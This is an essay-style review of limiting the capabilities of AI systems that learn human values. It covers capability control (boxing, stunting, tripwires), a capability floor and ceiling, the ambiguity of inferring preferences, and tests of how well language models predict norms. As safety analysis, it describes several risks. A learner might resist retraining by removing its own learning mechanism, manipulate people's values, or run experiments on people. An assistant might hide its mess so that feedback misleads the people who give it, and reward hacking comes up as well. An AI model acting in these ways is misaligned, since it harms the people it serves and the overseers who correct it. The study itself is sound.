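# Limiting the Capabilities of AI Systems That Learn Human Values

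## Value learners and the case for limiting them

Value learning is an approach to AI safety in which a system infers what people want from evidence such as their choices, ratings or writing, and then acts on what it has inferred. Sotala calls such a system a "value learner" in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*. Daniel Dewey suggested the method in 2011, according to the *Value Learning* entry on the forum LessWrong. One proposal for making a value learner safe is a capability limit, a deliberate restriction on what the system knows, how hard it optimises or what it can act on. However, a limit strict enough to prevent serious harm may also prevent the system from learning what people want.

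AI systems would need to learn human values because nobody has managed to write them down. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) compares the task to recognising cats in a video. A programmer who tries to define a cat by hand will probably fail, but can train a recogniser on labelled examples. Hand-written goals tend to go wrong because they leave things out. Soares discusses an early proposal to have a machine maximise signs of human happiness, as judged by a program trained on faces, voices and posture. The best-scoring plan would be to manufacture huge numbers of cheap animatronic figures that look happy.

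### A household assistant and its rewards

Suppose a family buys an assistant that orders the food, sets the heating and keeps the calendar. Nobody gives it a list of the family's preferences, so it has to infer them from choices. For ten weeks the family has bought the same cheap coffee. Perhaps they are careful with money, or perhaps they like the taste. A learner of the kind Dewey had in mind keeps both explanations and weighs each by its probability, so that the value of an action *a* is

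Σ P(Uᵢ | evidence) × Uᵢ(a)

where each Uᵢ is one candidate set of values. Say the assistant gives thrift a probability of 0.7 and taste 0.3, and a still cheaper brand comes on sale. Switching gains 2 points if thrift is the right explanation and loses 6 if taste is. The expected result is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 6 = −0.4, so the assistant stays with the old coffee, or asks.

The true reward is a function that scores outcomes by what the family wants. No one has access to it, so the assistant optimises a proxy reward, an imperfect substitute. In current practice, the proxy usually comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences. Engineers give the network pairs of menus along with the family's pick from each pair, and training adjusts the network until it scores the preferred menus higher. An assistant can then score well on the proxy but poorly on the true reward, which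 researchers call reward hacking. For example, if the family picks frozen pizza on evenings when everyone is tired, pizza earns a high score, and an assistant that fills the freezer with it does well on the proxy while the family eats badly.

A policy is the rule by which the assistant chooses its actions, and can be expressed as a probability for each action in each situation. The base policy is the assistant's ordinary behaviour, such as that of the underlying model before any reward training. Optimisation pressure is how strongly training or search pushes the system from the base policy towards a high proxy reward. An assistant is under light pressure if it drafts four menus and orders the best-scoring one, and under heavy pressure if it searches a million, which gives it far more chances to find a menu that the reward model overrates.

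KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, here how far the new policy π has moved from the base policy π₀:

D(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) ln [π(a) / π₀(a)]

If the base policy orders each of four dinners a quarter of the time, and the new policy orders curry 70% of the time and the others 10% each, the divergence is about 0.45. Ordering curry every night gives a divergence of ln 4, about 1.39. If the assistant always does something that the base policy would do once in a million times, the divergence is 13.8. The divergence measures how unusual the behaviour has become, but not whether it is harmful.

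### Stunting as a form of control

Much of the vocabulary for limiting AI systems comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom distinguishes capability control, which restricts what an AI can do, from motivation selection, which shapes its goals. Value learning is a form of motivation selection, so limiting a value learner's capabilities combines the two approaches. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 13* and John Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies both cover the relevant chapter and list four main methods of capability control.

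Boxing reduces the system's contact with the outside world, at the extreme to a text terminal that returns only "yes" or "no". Incentive methods arrange the system's surroundings so that cooperating serves its goals. In one of Bostrom's designs, the AI's final goal is to receive secret number sequences, each of which gives it 99% of the utility it still lacks, so a long-range plot never justifies even a small added risk of losing the next one. Tripwires are tests that shut the system down when it crosses some boundary, such as gaining a new ability.

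The remaining method, stunting, limits the system's faculties or its information. The household assistant might run on slow hardware with little memory, or it might know recipes and prices but nothing about banking. Bostrom worries, in Danaher's summary, that too much stunting leaves just another piece of dumb software, while too little leaves a system that can overcome its handicaps. Withholding data may also fail, because a sufficiently intelligent system might infer facts about other matters even from a data set confined to peptide chemistry. A value learner cannot avoid this problem because it needs data about people, and even a year of grocery orders reveals when someone is tired, ill or short of money. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gormann and Armstrong, 2022) treats a learner's knowledge of human irrationality as a hazard, along with its knowledge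 of human values.

Later authors have kept the idea but changed the details. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) recommends capping computing power and memory so that the system's abilities do not exceed human ones by several orders of magnitude. This cap is loose, since it would seem to permit a machine ten times as able as a person. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines a company, OpenMind, that lets an AI named Emma grow from rudimentary levels in small steps and rolls back any gain larger than the permitted step. The paper argues that it would be morally wrong to stunt a human being in this way for reasons that do not benefit her, so OpenMind owes some justification for stunting Emma. This objection applies only if Emma has interests that count, so it gives no reason to avoid limiting an assistant that has none.

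Stunting also differs from boxing in what it allows a developer to claim. Developers now write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes two arguments based on limited capability. In the stronger one, the developer argues that the system could not cause serious harm however anyone modified or used it. In the weaker one, the developer grants that the system could cause serious harm but argues that controls prevent it, and must also promise that nobody will steal the model's weights or remove the controls. Severe enough stunting could support the stronger argument if no one can easily restore what the developer removed, whereas boxing can support only the weaker one.

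Bostrom regards capability control as a stopgap. According to the reading-group notes, this is because a controlled AI stalls, and a less careful developer's uncontrolled AI may overtake it. This may be too pessimistic, according to the same notes, because a controlled system could be nearly as useful as an aligned one, or useful enough to help people reach a more stable situation.

### The value-loading bind

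Bostrom thinks developers must eventually give the system good motives, and his chapter on how to do so opens with a problem of timing. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 20*, from the same reading group, he says that an unintelligent system may be unable to "understand or even represent any humanly meaningful value", while a superintelligent one may be able to resist the attempt to change its motives. In motivational scaffolding, one of the techniques he considers, the developer gives the machine temporary values, lets it learn about the world, and replaces those values with the intended ones once its concepts are rich enough to express them. The developer may have little time to do this, because the swap must happen before the machine can defend its temporary values.

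According to the notes, a developer probably could not build a system clever enough to understand human values and leave it switched off until the right values are in place. The system gets its concepts by dealing with the world over time, so it must run to learn, and it needs some goal while it runs. Language models ease this problem because they acquire many human concepts by predicting text, before reward training pushes them towards any particular proxy. The computer scientist Ernest Davis also objected that understanding ordinary human ethics is one of the easier problems in AI.

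A machine can understand what its makers intended without being motivated to act on it. Soares points out that people know natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, yet use contraceptives without qualms. Soares also describes how a learner could resist further training without being hostile. Suppose the system currently rates outcomes full of animatronic figures highly and predicts that more training data would lower that rating. If it takes whichever available action it rates highest, and it can remove its own learning mechanism, it may do so.

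### Maxwell's sweet spot

John Maxwell suggests looking for an intelligence "sweet spot" that is "sufficient to understand human values without being dangerous". Alexey Turchin quotes this proposal in *possible dangers of the unrestricted value learners*, a post from about 2018 on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. Maxwell thinks it plausible that a sweet spot exists because individual people seem to occupy it. They can learn unfamiliar values, such as those of animals they study, and they are not intelligent enough to be dangerous.

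The part of the analogy about learning is weaker than it looks. A zoologist who studies wolves already has a lot in common with them. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Literature Review*, describe work by Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay that builds on seven emotional systems shared by mammals, including fear, care and play. Unlike a machine, the zoologist has felt these emotions, so an equally intelligent machine might need much more evidence to learn as much. A value learner must also act on the values it learns, which a zoologist studying wolves does not do.

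Maxwell's own post, "Friendly AI through Ontology Autogeneration", raises a further difficulty for systems that generate their own ontology, the set of concepts they use to describe the world. Maxwell argues that a system's first attempt will almost certainly either capture human values too coarsely or contain so many concepts that finding the values among them becomes a project in itself. More capability would reduce the coarseness but might make the values harder to find.

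Single human beings are mostly harmless for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. A person cannot be copied or sped up, and lives among others of about equal ability who can step in. None of this has to be true of software. A thousand copies of a human-level assistant, each running at ten times human speed, would do 10,000 years of one person's work in a year, and all of them would share the same mistakes about what people want. We can therefore infer little about the safety of a human-level system without also knowing the number of copies, their speed and what they can act on. A sweet spot in capability may well exist, but the example of individual people does not show where it is.

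Others have debated similar ideas. Joe Carlsmith later used the phrase for systems that can help greatly with safety but cannot yet overpower people. Rogero (2025), in *We won’t get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb*, rejects the idea that an AI could solve the alignment problem and still be too dumb to rebel. Solving alignment is much harder than learning one family's tastes, so even if Rogero is right, Maxwell's spot could still exist for simpler tasks.

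### Harm done while still learning

A value learner that starts to act before it has finished learning faces a problem that Turchin's post compares to the chicken and the egg. To extract human values safely, the system would already have to know them, or at least have some rules for safe extraction. Turchin lists four ways such a learner can do harm.

A value learner may affect the world far too much, a failure Turchin calls "paperclipping" after the thought experiment about a machine that turns everything into paperclips. It might build more and more computers to model values, or never count its work as finished and take control of whatever would let it continue. Turchin expects good value learning to take between days and years and involve only a few people, so limiting its time and resources should hinder it little. The learner may also run cruel experiments on people, even causing pain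 or performing brain surgery. A milder experiment would be a home assistant turning off the heating in January to see how much the family minds. If the learner simulates people in enough detail to learn their preferences, the simulations might suffer too.

The third danger is manipulation, in which the system changes people's values to make them simpler, or presses people to approve of what it does. Suppose the assistant stops offering vegetables, and after a year nobody asks for them. The family's choices now fit the reward model closely. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) explains that the conflict between learning future values and following current ones gives an agent a motive to interfere with how its values are chosen. The paper also presents an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem, so the motive depends on the agent's design.

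The last danger is that the learner settles on a wrong model of what people want. Soares retells a parable about a program trained to spot tanks hidden in woods. The photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny one, so the program learned to distinguish the weather instead. It did very well on the test pictures because they came from the same two days. Similarly, an assistant trained only on ordinary weeks could pass every test drawn from ordinary weeks and still respond badly when someone falls ill.

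Turchin concludes from this that failed value learners may be the most dangerous AIs of all, because less capable systems are too weak to do as much damage and successful learners are safe. According to Turchin, a value learner "by definition" has at least human capabilities and is not yet aligned. This definition is too strong, since a program can learn which coffee a family likes with nothing close to human ability. The ranking is also doubtful, because a system more capable than the failed learner, built with no attempt to learn values, would be no better aligned and could do more damage. A narrower claim is still correct. If a system's skill at acting grows faster than its errors about values shrink, the harm it can do rises during learning, and it falls again only if the errors eventually shrink fast enough.

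Turchin's remedies include "artificial stupidity", recorded data in place of live contact with people, and a built-in model of what people generally want. The built-in model matters most for the household assistant. Turchin considers a learner that starts with no information about people the most dangerous kind. A robot sold with a model of basic human needs, such as survival and freedom from pain, has only personal tastes left to learn, and he thinks it generally safe. But someone has to build that model first, and Turchin asks whether building a safe value learner already requires solving the whole alignment problem. If it does, using AI to learn human values would not make safety any simpler. Limiting the learner's capability is one way to avoid that conclusion, because a weak enough learner can get values wrong without causing a disaster.

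### Floor, ceiling and workable range

The capability floor is the minimum capability a system needs to learn human values well enough for its task. The capability ceiling is the level above which a system with imperfectly learned values can do unacceptable harm. The workable range lies between the two, and it may be empty.

The minimum capability a value learner needs and the maximum it can safely have both depend on the circumstances. Choosing coffee takes less understanding than caring for a frail grandparent, so the minimum is lower. Access to the family's bank account lowers the maximum, because the same mistake can do more harm. The maximum is also hard to determine exactly. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) argues that nobody can fully know the consequences of actions, so no clear line separates capability limits that guarantee good outcomes from those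 that don't. A prudent designer will set the limit below any estimate of this maximum.

Someone who sets or judges a limit can estimate the floor for the task and the ceiling for the setting, then check that the proposed limit falls between them. If the floor is above the ceiling, no limit will work, and the designer has to choose an easier task, improve the learning or reduce what the system can act on.

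## Working out how much about people the learner must be able to infer

A learner that has less to learn needs less capability. However, any system that infers values from behaviour must also allow for people's mistakes, and extra intelligence does not reveal which choices are mistakes.

### Choosing what to learn

*Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on the reference site Arbital, describes two ends of a spectrum. An ambitious value learner learns a person's preferences about the very long term. If the person died tomorrow, it could keep pursuing their goals, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would have wanted. A narrow value learner learns the smaller goals the person is pursuing now, such as making an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It may correct errors the person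 would recognise as errors, but it does not replace their plans with its own.

A learner with the narrow target doesn't have to infer as much about people, because it avoids questions that people cannot answer themselves. People are inconsistent about how to weigh their own welfare against that of others, and Christiano doubts that there is always a single fact about what they want. An ambitious learner would also need views on population ethics and on which creatures matter. Christiano thinks it is unclear how to solve this problem even with unlimited computing power, so there may be no achievable level of ability that is enough for the ambitious target. Where preferences are unclear, a narrow learner only has to do about as well as a person would. The household assistant has to know that the family wants dinner by seven and that one child can't eat nuts, but not whether the parents should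 have another child.

The narrow target also has a drawback. Christiano admits that a clever enough machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and that people will eventually want to use those plans. He still expects narrow learning to achieve more than it appears to. People have clear instrumental goals (goals they pursue for the sake of something else), such as gaining resources or keeping control of their AI systems. A narrow learner could pursue these as ingeniously as it can, or help people avoid errors as they work out what they want. This defence is less useful for a limited system, because a machine that gathers resources very ingeniously may already be above the capability ceiling.

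Instrumental goals can also stop being useful. Suppose the assistant learns that the family likes collecting supermarket points, and then the supermarket ends the scheme. An assistant that has learned only that the family likes points will keep collecting them. To notice the problem, it needs some idea of what the points were for, so even a narrow learner must know a little about people's deeper goals.

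Basic human needs are an even smaller target. *Needs-aware Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proposes AI that serves human needs, and *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (2023) proposes five values grounded in human survival. A contributor to *Grounding value learning in evolutionary psychology*, a LessWrong discussion, would define human values as only those that people generally agree on. A developer can supply these shared needs once, as in the built-in model that Turchin recommends. Specifying them also takes less information than specifying everything a person cares about.

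But a short list of needs is a poor goal to maximise. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that when an objective covers only some of the variables, an optimiser will often push the others to extreme values. An assistant that maximised the family's nutrition and safety might feed them paste and keep them indoors, because its list leaves out taste and freedom. Basic needs work better as constraints on a narrow learner, which can then learn about coffee and bedtimes without sacrificing anyone's health.

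Most research takes preferences as the target without much discussion. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) examined 94 papers on value alignment and found that most do not define values and use preferences instead. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that the standard training methods also assume a reward function describes human preferences well. To infer such a function from people's choices, a system needs some model of how those choices relate to what people want.

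### Four explanations of a slice of cake

Suppose Anna, the mother in the family, picks cake over salad every day. She may prefer cake, or she may want to eat well but keep giving in to temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we cannot tell which is true from her behaviour.

The proof represents a person as a pair (p, R). The reward R scores each action in each situation from −1 to 1. The planner p is whatever turns that reward into behaviour, including the person's skill, biases and forgetfulness. A pair fits Anna if p(R) = π, where π is her policy. The proof assumes that the learner is given π exactly, so it can predict what Anna will do in any situation. Even then, it cannot work out R, because for any reward, some planner produces Anna's behaviour, namely one that ignores the reward and takes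 the cake.

Here are four pairs that fit.

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | Predicted choice | What an assistant maximising the reward serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Cake | Cake |
| Anti-rational: picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Cake | Salad |
| Fixed habit: picks cake whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Cake | Either |
| Impatient: halves any reward that comes later | 0.6 | 1 | Cake | Salad |

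If Anna is an impatient planner, she enjoys cake now but would get the health benefits of salad later. She counts those benefits as 0.5, less than the 0.6 for cake, so she eats cake even though salad would be better for her by her own standards. Many people would find this the most natural explanation of her behavior, but it predicts nothing that the other three do not.

Watching Anna in restaurants or on holiday would not help, because each planner can be extended to cover whatever she does there. This ambiguity is worse than others that researchers already knew about. Doubling all the rewards, for instance, never changes which choice is best, so it does no harm if the learner cannot tell the two scales apart. Confusing a reward with its opposite does change which choice is best, and the learner would keep serving Anna the wrong dinner.

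The possible loss is large. Regret measures this loss as the best available score minus the score the assistant gets. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem from Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the assistant does, some reward function gives it at least half the worst possible regret. In Anna's case, the worst regret for one meal is 2, when the assistant serves a dish worth −1 and the other is worth 1. An assistant that tosses a coin has an expected regret of at most 1, and no other way of choosing can guarantee less.

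### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this rule, Occam's razor, is not enough for the learner to identify the right theory of a person's values. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

Running the planner on the reward in the shortest pair that fits Anna gives her policy. A few more lines of code turn that policy into a fixed habit with zero reward, or into a rational planner whose reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else, so both of these pairs are almost as short as the shortest pair. If (p, R) fits, so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its negative. The two minus signs cancel and add almost no length,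 so Anna's true reward and its exact opposite have nearly the same complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that counting a program's running time along with its length does not solve the problem.

They then argue that a reasonable account of a person is longer than these artificial ones. It has to include the size of each bias, and biases vary in odd ways. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and the same person's view may change with the order of the questions.

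This part of the argument is weaker, and the paper offers it only as a conjecture. A reasonable account of Anna is no doubt complicated, but so is Anna. If her brain really does pursue goals and plan badly, the shortest program that produces her behaviour may be one that describes those goals and that planning. One reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), the conference that published the paper, called a similar assumption in the submitted version unjustified, though the authors' reply convinced the reviewer. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity would favour the right pair by only a few lines of code, a margin small enough that the choice of programming language could reverse it.

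### What extra intelligence cannot supply

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post that builds on the planner result, notes that no data can distinguish two theories that always make the same predictions, and that either will do for making predictions. This does not matter much in physics. But an assistant has to choose what to serve Anna as well as predict what she will do, and accounts of her that predict the same behaviour can recommend different dinners.

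More intelligence mainly improves prediction, and the proof already assumes that the learner predicts perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that present methods cannot find a reasonable reward function "no matter how powerful they become". The methods need what the paper calls normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that a learner cannot get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

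To meet the capability floor, the learner must therefore be able to model people's behaviour and start with roughly correct assumptions about their errors. A modest system that assumes people are impatient about food might understand Anna better than a much more capable system that assumes nothing about people's errors. Raising the capability limit will not fix a learner whose assumptions are wrong. Developers can supply the assumptions, so that part of the floor requires no capability from the learner.

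People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as a sign that people share normative assumptions. Language models absorb many of these assumptions from human writing, but experiments are needed to determine how reliably they do so.

A learner might also look at how a person reached a decision. In the paper's example, Alice calls a bet at poker with a strong hand. She may want to win money and have judged the odds from the cards. Or she may want to let Bob win, because she is attracted to him, and have decided from his confident manner that he holds the better hand. She calls in either case, but an observer who could read the steps of her reasoning could tell which explanation was right. The observer would still have to know what the symbols in her head mean, which is much harder to work out for a brain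 than for a program whose parts are labelled.

### Assumptions that developers build in

Developers can model how people err, but the model will never be exactly right. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much a flawed model of the human affects the reward a learner infers. Its first theorem shows that when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. But the proof places the model's error at exactly the actions the learner observes, which is unlikely in practice.

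Their second theorem gives a bound:

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[D(π\*‖π̃)]

Here θ\* stands for the reward parameters the learner would infer with a correct model of the person, and θ̃ for those it infers with its actual model. D is the KL divergence between the person's real behaviour π\* and the modelled behaviour π̃. The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. With c = 4 and an average divergence of 0.1, the expected squared error is at most 0.05, and halving the divergence halves the bound. The theorem assumes that behaviour responds to rewards in a regular way, so that making cake tastier never pushes Anna towards salad. This assumption fails in a simple navigation problem given in the paper.

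Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on a video game in which players land a spacecraft. Ten people played, and many crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. The learner's estimate of where the players were trying to land improved as the researchers moved its model of them from near-perfect play towards real human play. This is encouraging, but the learner had to find only one number. The researchers also assume that a single reward best explains the data, which sets aside the ambiguity between Anna's reward and its opposite. Their result suggests that the assumptions a developer supplies about people can be somewhat wrong and still be useful.

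Some wrong assumptions do more harm than others. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper buys the flashier of two packages because they cannot judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that does not realise this concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the extreme case, the robot mistakes the person's choice for the worst possible one and learns the opposite of what they want.

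A known bias can even help a learner infer what a person values. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, describes a person choosing whether to go near a hole to reach one of two rewards. A rational person stays away whatever the rewards are worth, so the learner finds out nothing about how they value them. An over-optimistic person heads for the reward they value more, so a learner that knows about the optimism can infer more from this person than from the rational one.

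### Assumptions learned from data

Developers might prefer the system to learn people's biases for itself. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with simulated people moving around a grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some were perfectly rational, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted by nearby rewards. A neural network had to learn both how these simulated people planned and what they wanted.

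The researchers then measured how much reward an agent could collect by acting on what the network had inferred. When the network started out imitating a rational planner and then adjusted to the data, the agent collected about 86% of the maximum. Without that starting point, it collected about 3%. Yet the network without it predicted behaviour better on new grids, getting 72% of a rational demonstrator's moves right, against 64% for the other network. It could predict what people do but had inferred almost nothing about what they want, as the planner result would suggest.

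Learning did help once some assumption was in place. An agent that assumed everyone was perfectly rational collected 67% of the maximum, and one that allowed for random errors collected 80%. A network that first saw thousands of examples with known rewards reached almost 90%. Shah and colleagues used simple simulations without real people, so these percentages are little evidence of how well such systems would do in households. But the gap between 86% and 3% does show how much can be gained from the weak assumption that people are roughly good at getting what they want.

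The learner could also ask people about their values. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) describes a method in which a chatbot interviews people about their values and then asks which values are wiser in a particular situation. If Anna says she wishes she ate more salad, the explanation that she is impatient looks much better. But her remark is also behaviour, and someone could extend the anti-rational planner to predict it. The remark counts as evidence only if the learner assumes that people mostly mean what they say. That is reasonable, but Anna might say it to sound virtuous.

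Answers can mislead even when people are honest. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies people who compare outcomes they can only partly see. Suppose the family judges the assistant's cleaning by the look of the kitchen, and the assistant has hidden the dirty pans in the oven. Even if the learner knows what the family believes about what they can't see, the family's feedback may fit a reward that ranks the worst action highest. People may also have no preference between two very different options. If the assistant makes them choose, they may pick one today and the other tomorrow. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) shows that a fully rational person then looks like someone who makes random errors.

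A learner can get by with inferring less about people if it does not have to settle on one explanation of their feedback. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping every reward function that fits the feedback and choosing the action that does best in the worst case. Suppose an assistant thinks Anna is either rational, with cake worth 1 and salad 0, or impatient, with cake worth 0.6 and salad 1. A salad followed by a small slice of cake might score 0.7 under either explanation. The worst-case scores for cake alone and salad alone are 0.6 and 0, so the assistant serves both. But if the learner must also consider the opposite of every reward function, any action that does well under one does badly under another, so the method works only after other assumptions have ruled out the absurd candidates.

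### Labelled outcomes and questions

A system can also learn from outcomes that people have labelled good or bad, which Soares calls inductive value learning. The system builds a model of the world, predicts the outcome of each action and takes the action whose outcome it rates highest. It adjusts its ratings with each labelled example. In the household, a developer might label a warm meal eaten together as good and an empty fridge as bad. The system then no longer has to guess from Anna's choices whether she is impatient, although the person who writes the labels can be wrong too.

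No set of labels covers everything, so Soares wants the system to find the features that its examples leave open and ask about them. But it might ask too many useless questions. He imagines a system that asks about wind patterns in its first week and differences in elevation in its second, and doesn't ask whether happy people need brains until long after the programmers have lost interest. Asking reduces how much the system must infer, but it still needs a rough idea of what people care about to put the important questions first.

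Labels also depend on the concepts the system uses to describe the world. Soares gives the example of a machine that learns the goal of making diamond from examples labelled by their carbon atoms. If it later adopts a theory of protons, neutrons and electrons, it may find no "carbon atoms" in its new model and lose track of its goal. Better knowledge can therefore break values that the system had learned correctly.

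More capability can also make people's answers less reliable. Every question influences the person a little, and a superintelligent system searching for persuasive moral arguments might find some that are convincing but invalid. Asking people whether such an argument is valid would be useless, because it would already have persuaded them. A weaker system is less likely to find such arguments, so asking people what they want suits a limited learner.

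### Outcomes that nobody has chosen

Even a learner that understood all of Anna's choices would have seen only a small part of what she cares about. For example, she has never had to choose whether to have a scorpion in her bedroom. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the value generalisation problem. Because a person's behaviour shows only some of their values, a learner can be right about all the outcomes it has seen and wrong about the rest.

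The problem gets worse as a system becomes more capable, because it can affect more outcomes and must infer how people value each of them. A program that picks the next song only has to infer taste in music. Statistics work well for this, and Spotify can predict whether a listener will enjoy a band they have never heard. A system more powerful than people would need to infer what they think of new technologies and unprecedented disasters, for which there are no past choices to count. Many ordinary values also depend on personal circumstances that few others share.

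De Font-Reaulx's solution is to infer values from other values. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten health and bodily integrity. Many values are instrumental in this way. A system that knows the more basic values, and what the person believes about cause and effect, can work out the others. In simplified form, his formula for the value of an outcome *o* is

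V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is the value that *o* has in itself, and each impact is the expected value of a further outcome xᵢ if *o* happens minus its expected value if *o* does not. Take his example of Miriam, who is considering a flu vaccine. Say that having the flu is worth −50 to her, and she believes the vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 8%. Its impact is (0.08 × −50) − (0.20 × −50) = 6. If a sore arm is worth −1, the vaccine is worth 5 to her. If she is already immune, it is worth −1. A method that records only that Miriam chose the vaccine might conclude that she enjoys being vaccinated, and would miss the reason.

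This approach should work best for large disasters, because almost any disaster damages health, safety and other things that nearly everyone values. It helps less when basic values conflict. For example, the assistant could read Anna's messages to check whether she is ill, which would protect her health but invade her privacy. The formula gives an answer only if the assistant already knows how much she values each. De Font-Reaulx also assumes that people's values fit together fairly rationally, which is an assumption about the planner.

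The formula uses the person's own beliefs, which may be false. De Font-Reaulx asks what an AI should do for someone who smokes only because they think it barely affects their health. The AI could help them get cigarettes, or act on what they would want if they knew the facts. He leaves the question open, and the AI will not learn the answer by watching the smoker.

A developer can avoid many of these questions by restricting what the system can affect. An assistant that can order food but has no access to Anna's messages does not need to know how she weighs health against privacy. Such restrictions reduce both how much the system must be able to infer about people and how much harm it can do.

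## Testing whether a system understands human values well enough

Before anyone could measure how well machines understand human values, Ernest Davis (2014) argued, against Bostrom, in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* that ethics is one of the easier problems in AI. Bostrom had stressed how far moral terms are from the machine operations that make up a program, and compared the difficulty to that of computer vision. Davis pointed out that vision is itself a central problem in AI, and that Bostrom assumes researchers will solve it.

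Davis also argued that a dangerous AI would need to understand ethics. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence with great powers of social manipulation, but a machine that seemed completely amoral would be bad at manipulating people. If Davis is right, a system reaches the capability floor before it becomes dangerously manipulative, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to set a limit. But a system can break into computers without understanding what people consider right. Moral understanding can also be used to exploit people as well as help them. An assistant that knows what Anna feels guilty about can comfort her or use her guilt to sell her things.

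Davis saw little technical difficulty in getting a machine that understands morality to follow it. He proposed choosing admirable people who are dead, so that the AI can't change their minds, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He meant this as a minimum standard to prevent catastrophes, and admitted that it requires an AI with very powerful understanding. One commenter on *Superintelligence 20* objected that the AI could rewrite the books that describe these people. Another thought Davis greatly underestimated how many new moral questions would arise. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, complained in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that he attributed stronger claims to Bostrom than Bostrom had made. These replies don't settle whether machines can easily understand ethics, a question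 researchers can now test on language models.

### Predicting what people find acceptable

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. They had ratings from 555 Americans, each of whom had judged 50 scenarios on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). They then asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to estimate the average rating for every scenario. Its estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, a smaller error than any of the 555 participants made. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each did better than at least 96% of the participants.

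This comparison favours the models. The participants gave their own opinions, while the models estimated the average, so a person who thinks it is fine to sing on a bus counts as inaccurate. In a fairer test, people would estimate the average too, as Strimling and colleagues acknowledge. The result is still good evidence that these models can predict what Americans in general find acceptable.

GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.73, while people rated it 6.43, perhaps because they were thinking of hymns and prayers. All four models rated kissing at the movies as more acceptable than people did, and mumbling there as less acceptable. When one model rated a scenario too high or too low, the others tended to do the same, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.60. A developer who uses one model to check another will therefore miss some of the mistakes that both make.

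### How small a model does well

Those were all large commercial models, but the floor depends on the least capable system that can do the job. Researchers often use a model's parameter count as a rough measure of its capability, where parameters are the numbers adjusted during training.

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested models with about 4 billion parameters or more on 68 sentences. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to selling counterfeit cancer medicine, and made four versions of each with different numbers of grammatical errors. About 41 people rated how moral each sentence was. The ratings from Qwen2.5, which has 7 billion parameters, had a correlation of 0.97 with the human averages, where 1 is a perfect match. Those from Gemma-3, which has 27 billion, had a correlation of 0.98. A model small enough to run on a good laptop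 can thus tell plainly good actions from plainly bad ones about as well as one four times its size.

The small model was worse at separating morality from other things. It scored a grammatically correct sentence about someone abandoning their children at a rest stop −3.77 for grammar, on a scale from −10 to 10. Cho and colleagues also put objects such as watches in the background of each action and asked what the objects were worth. Qwen2.5's answers correlated more strongly with the morality of the action (0.73) than with the real price (0.24). An assistant with this fault might overestimate the value of a jar of jam because a charity sells it. Larger models did not reliably avoid the problem, since parameter count had almost no correlation with how much a model confused the two kinds of value.

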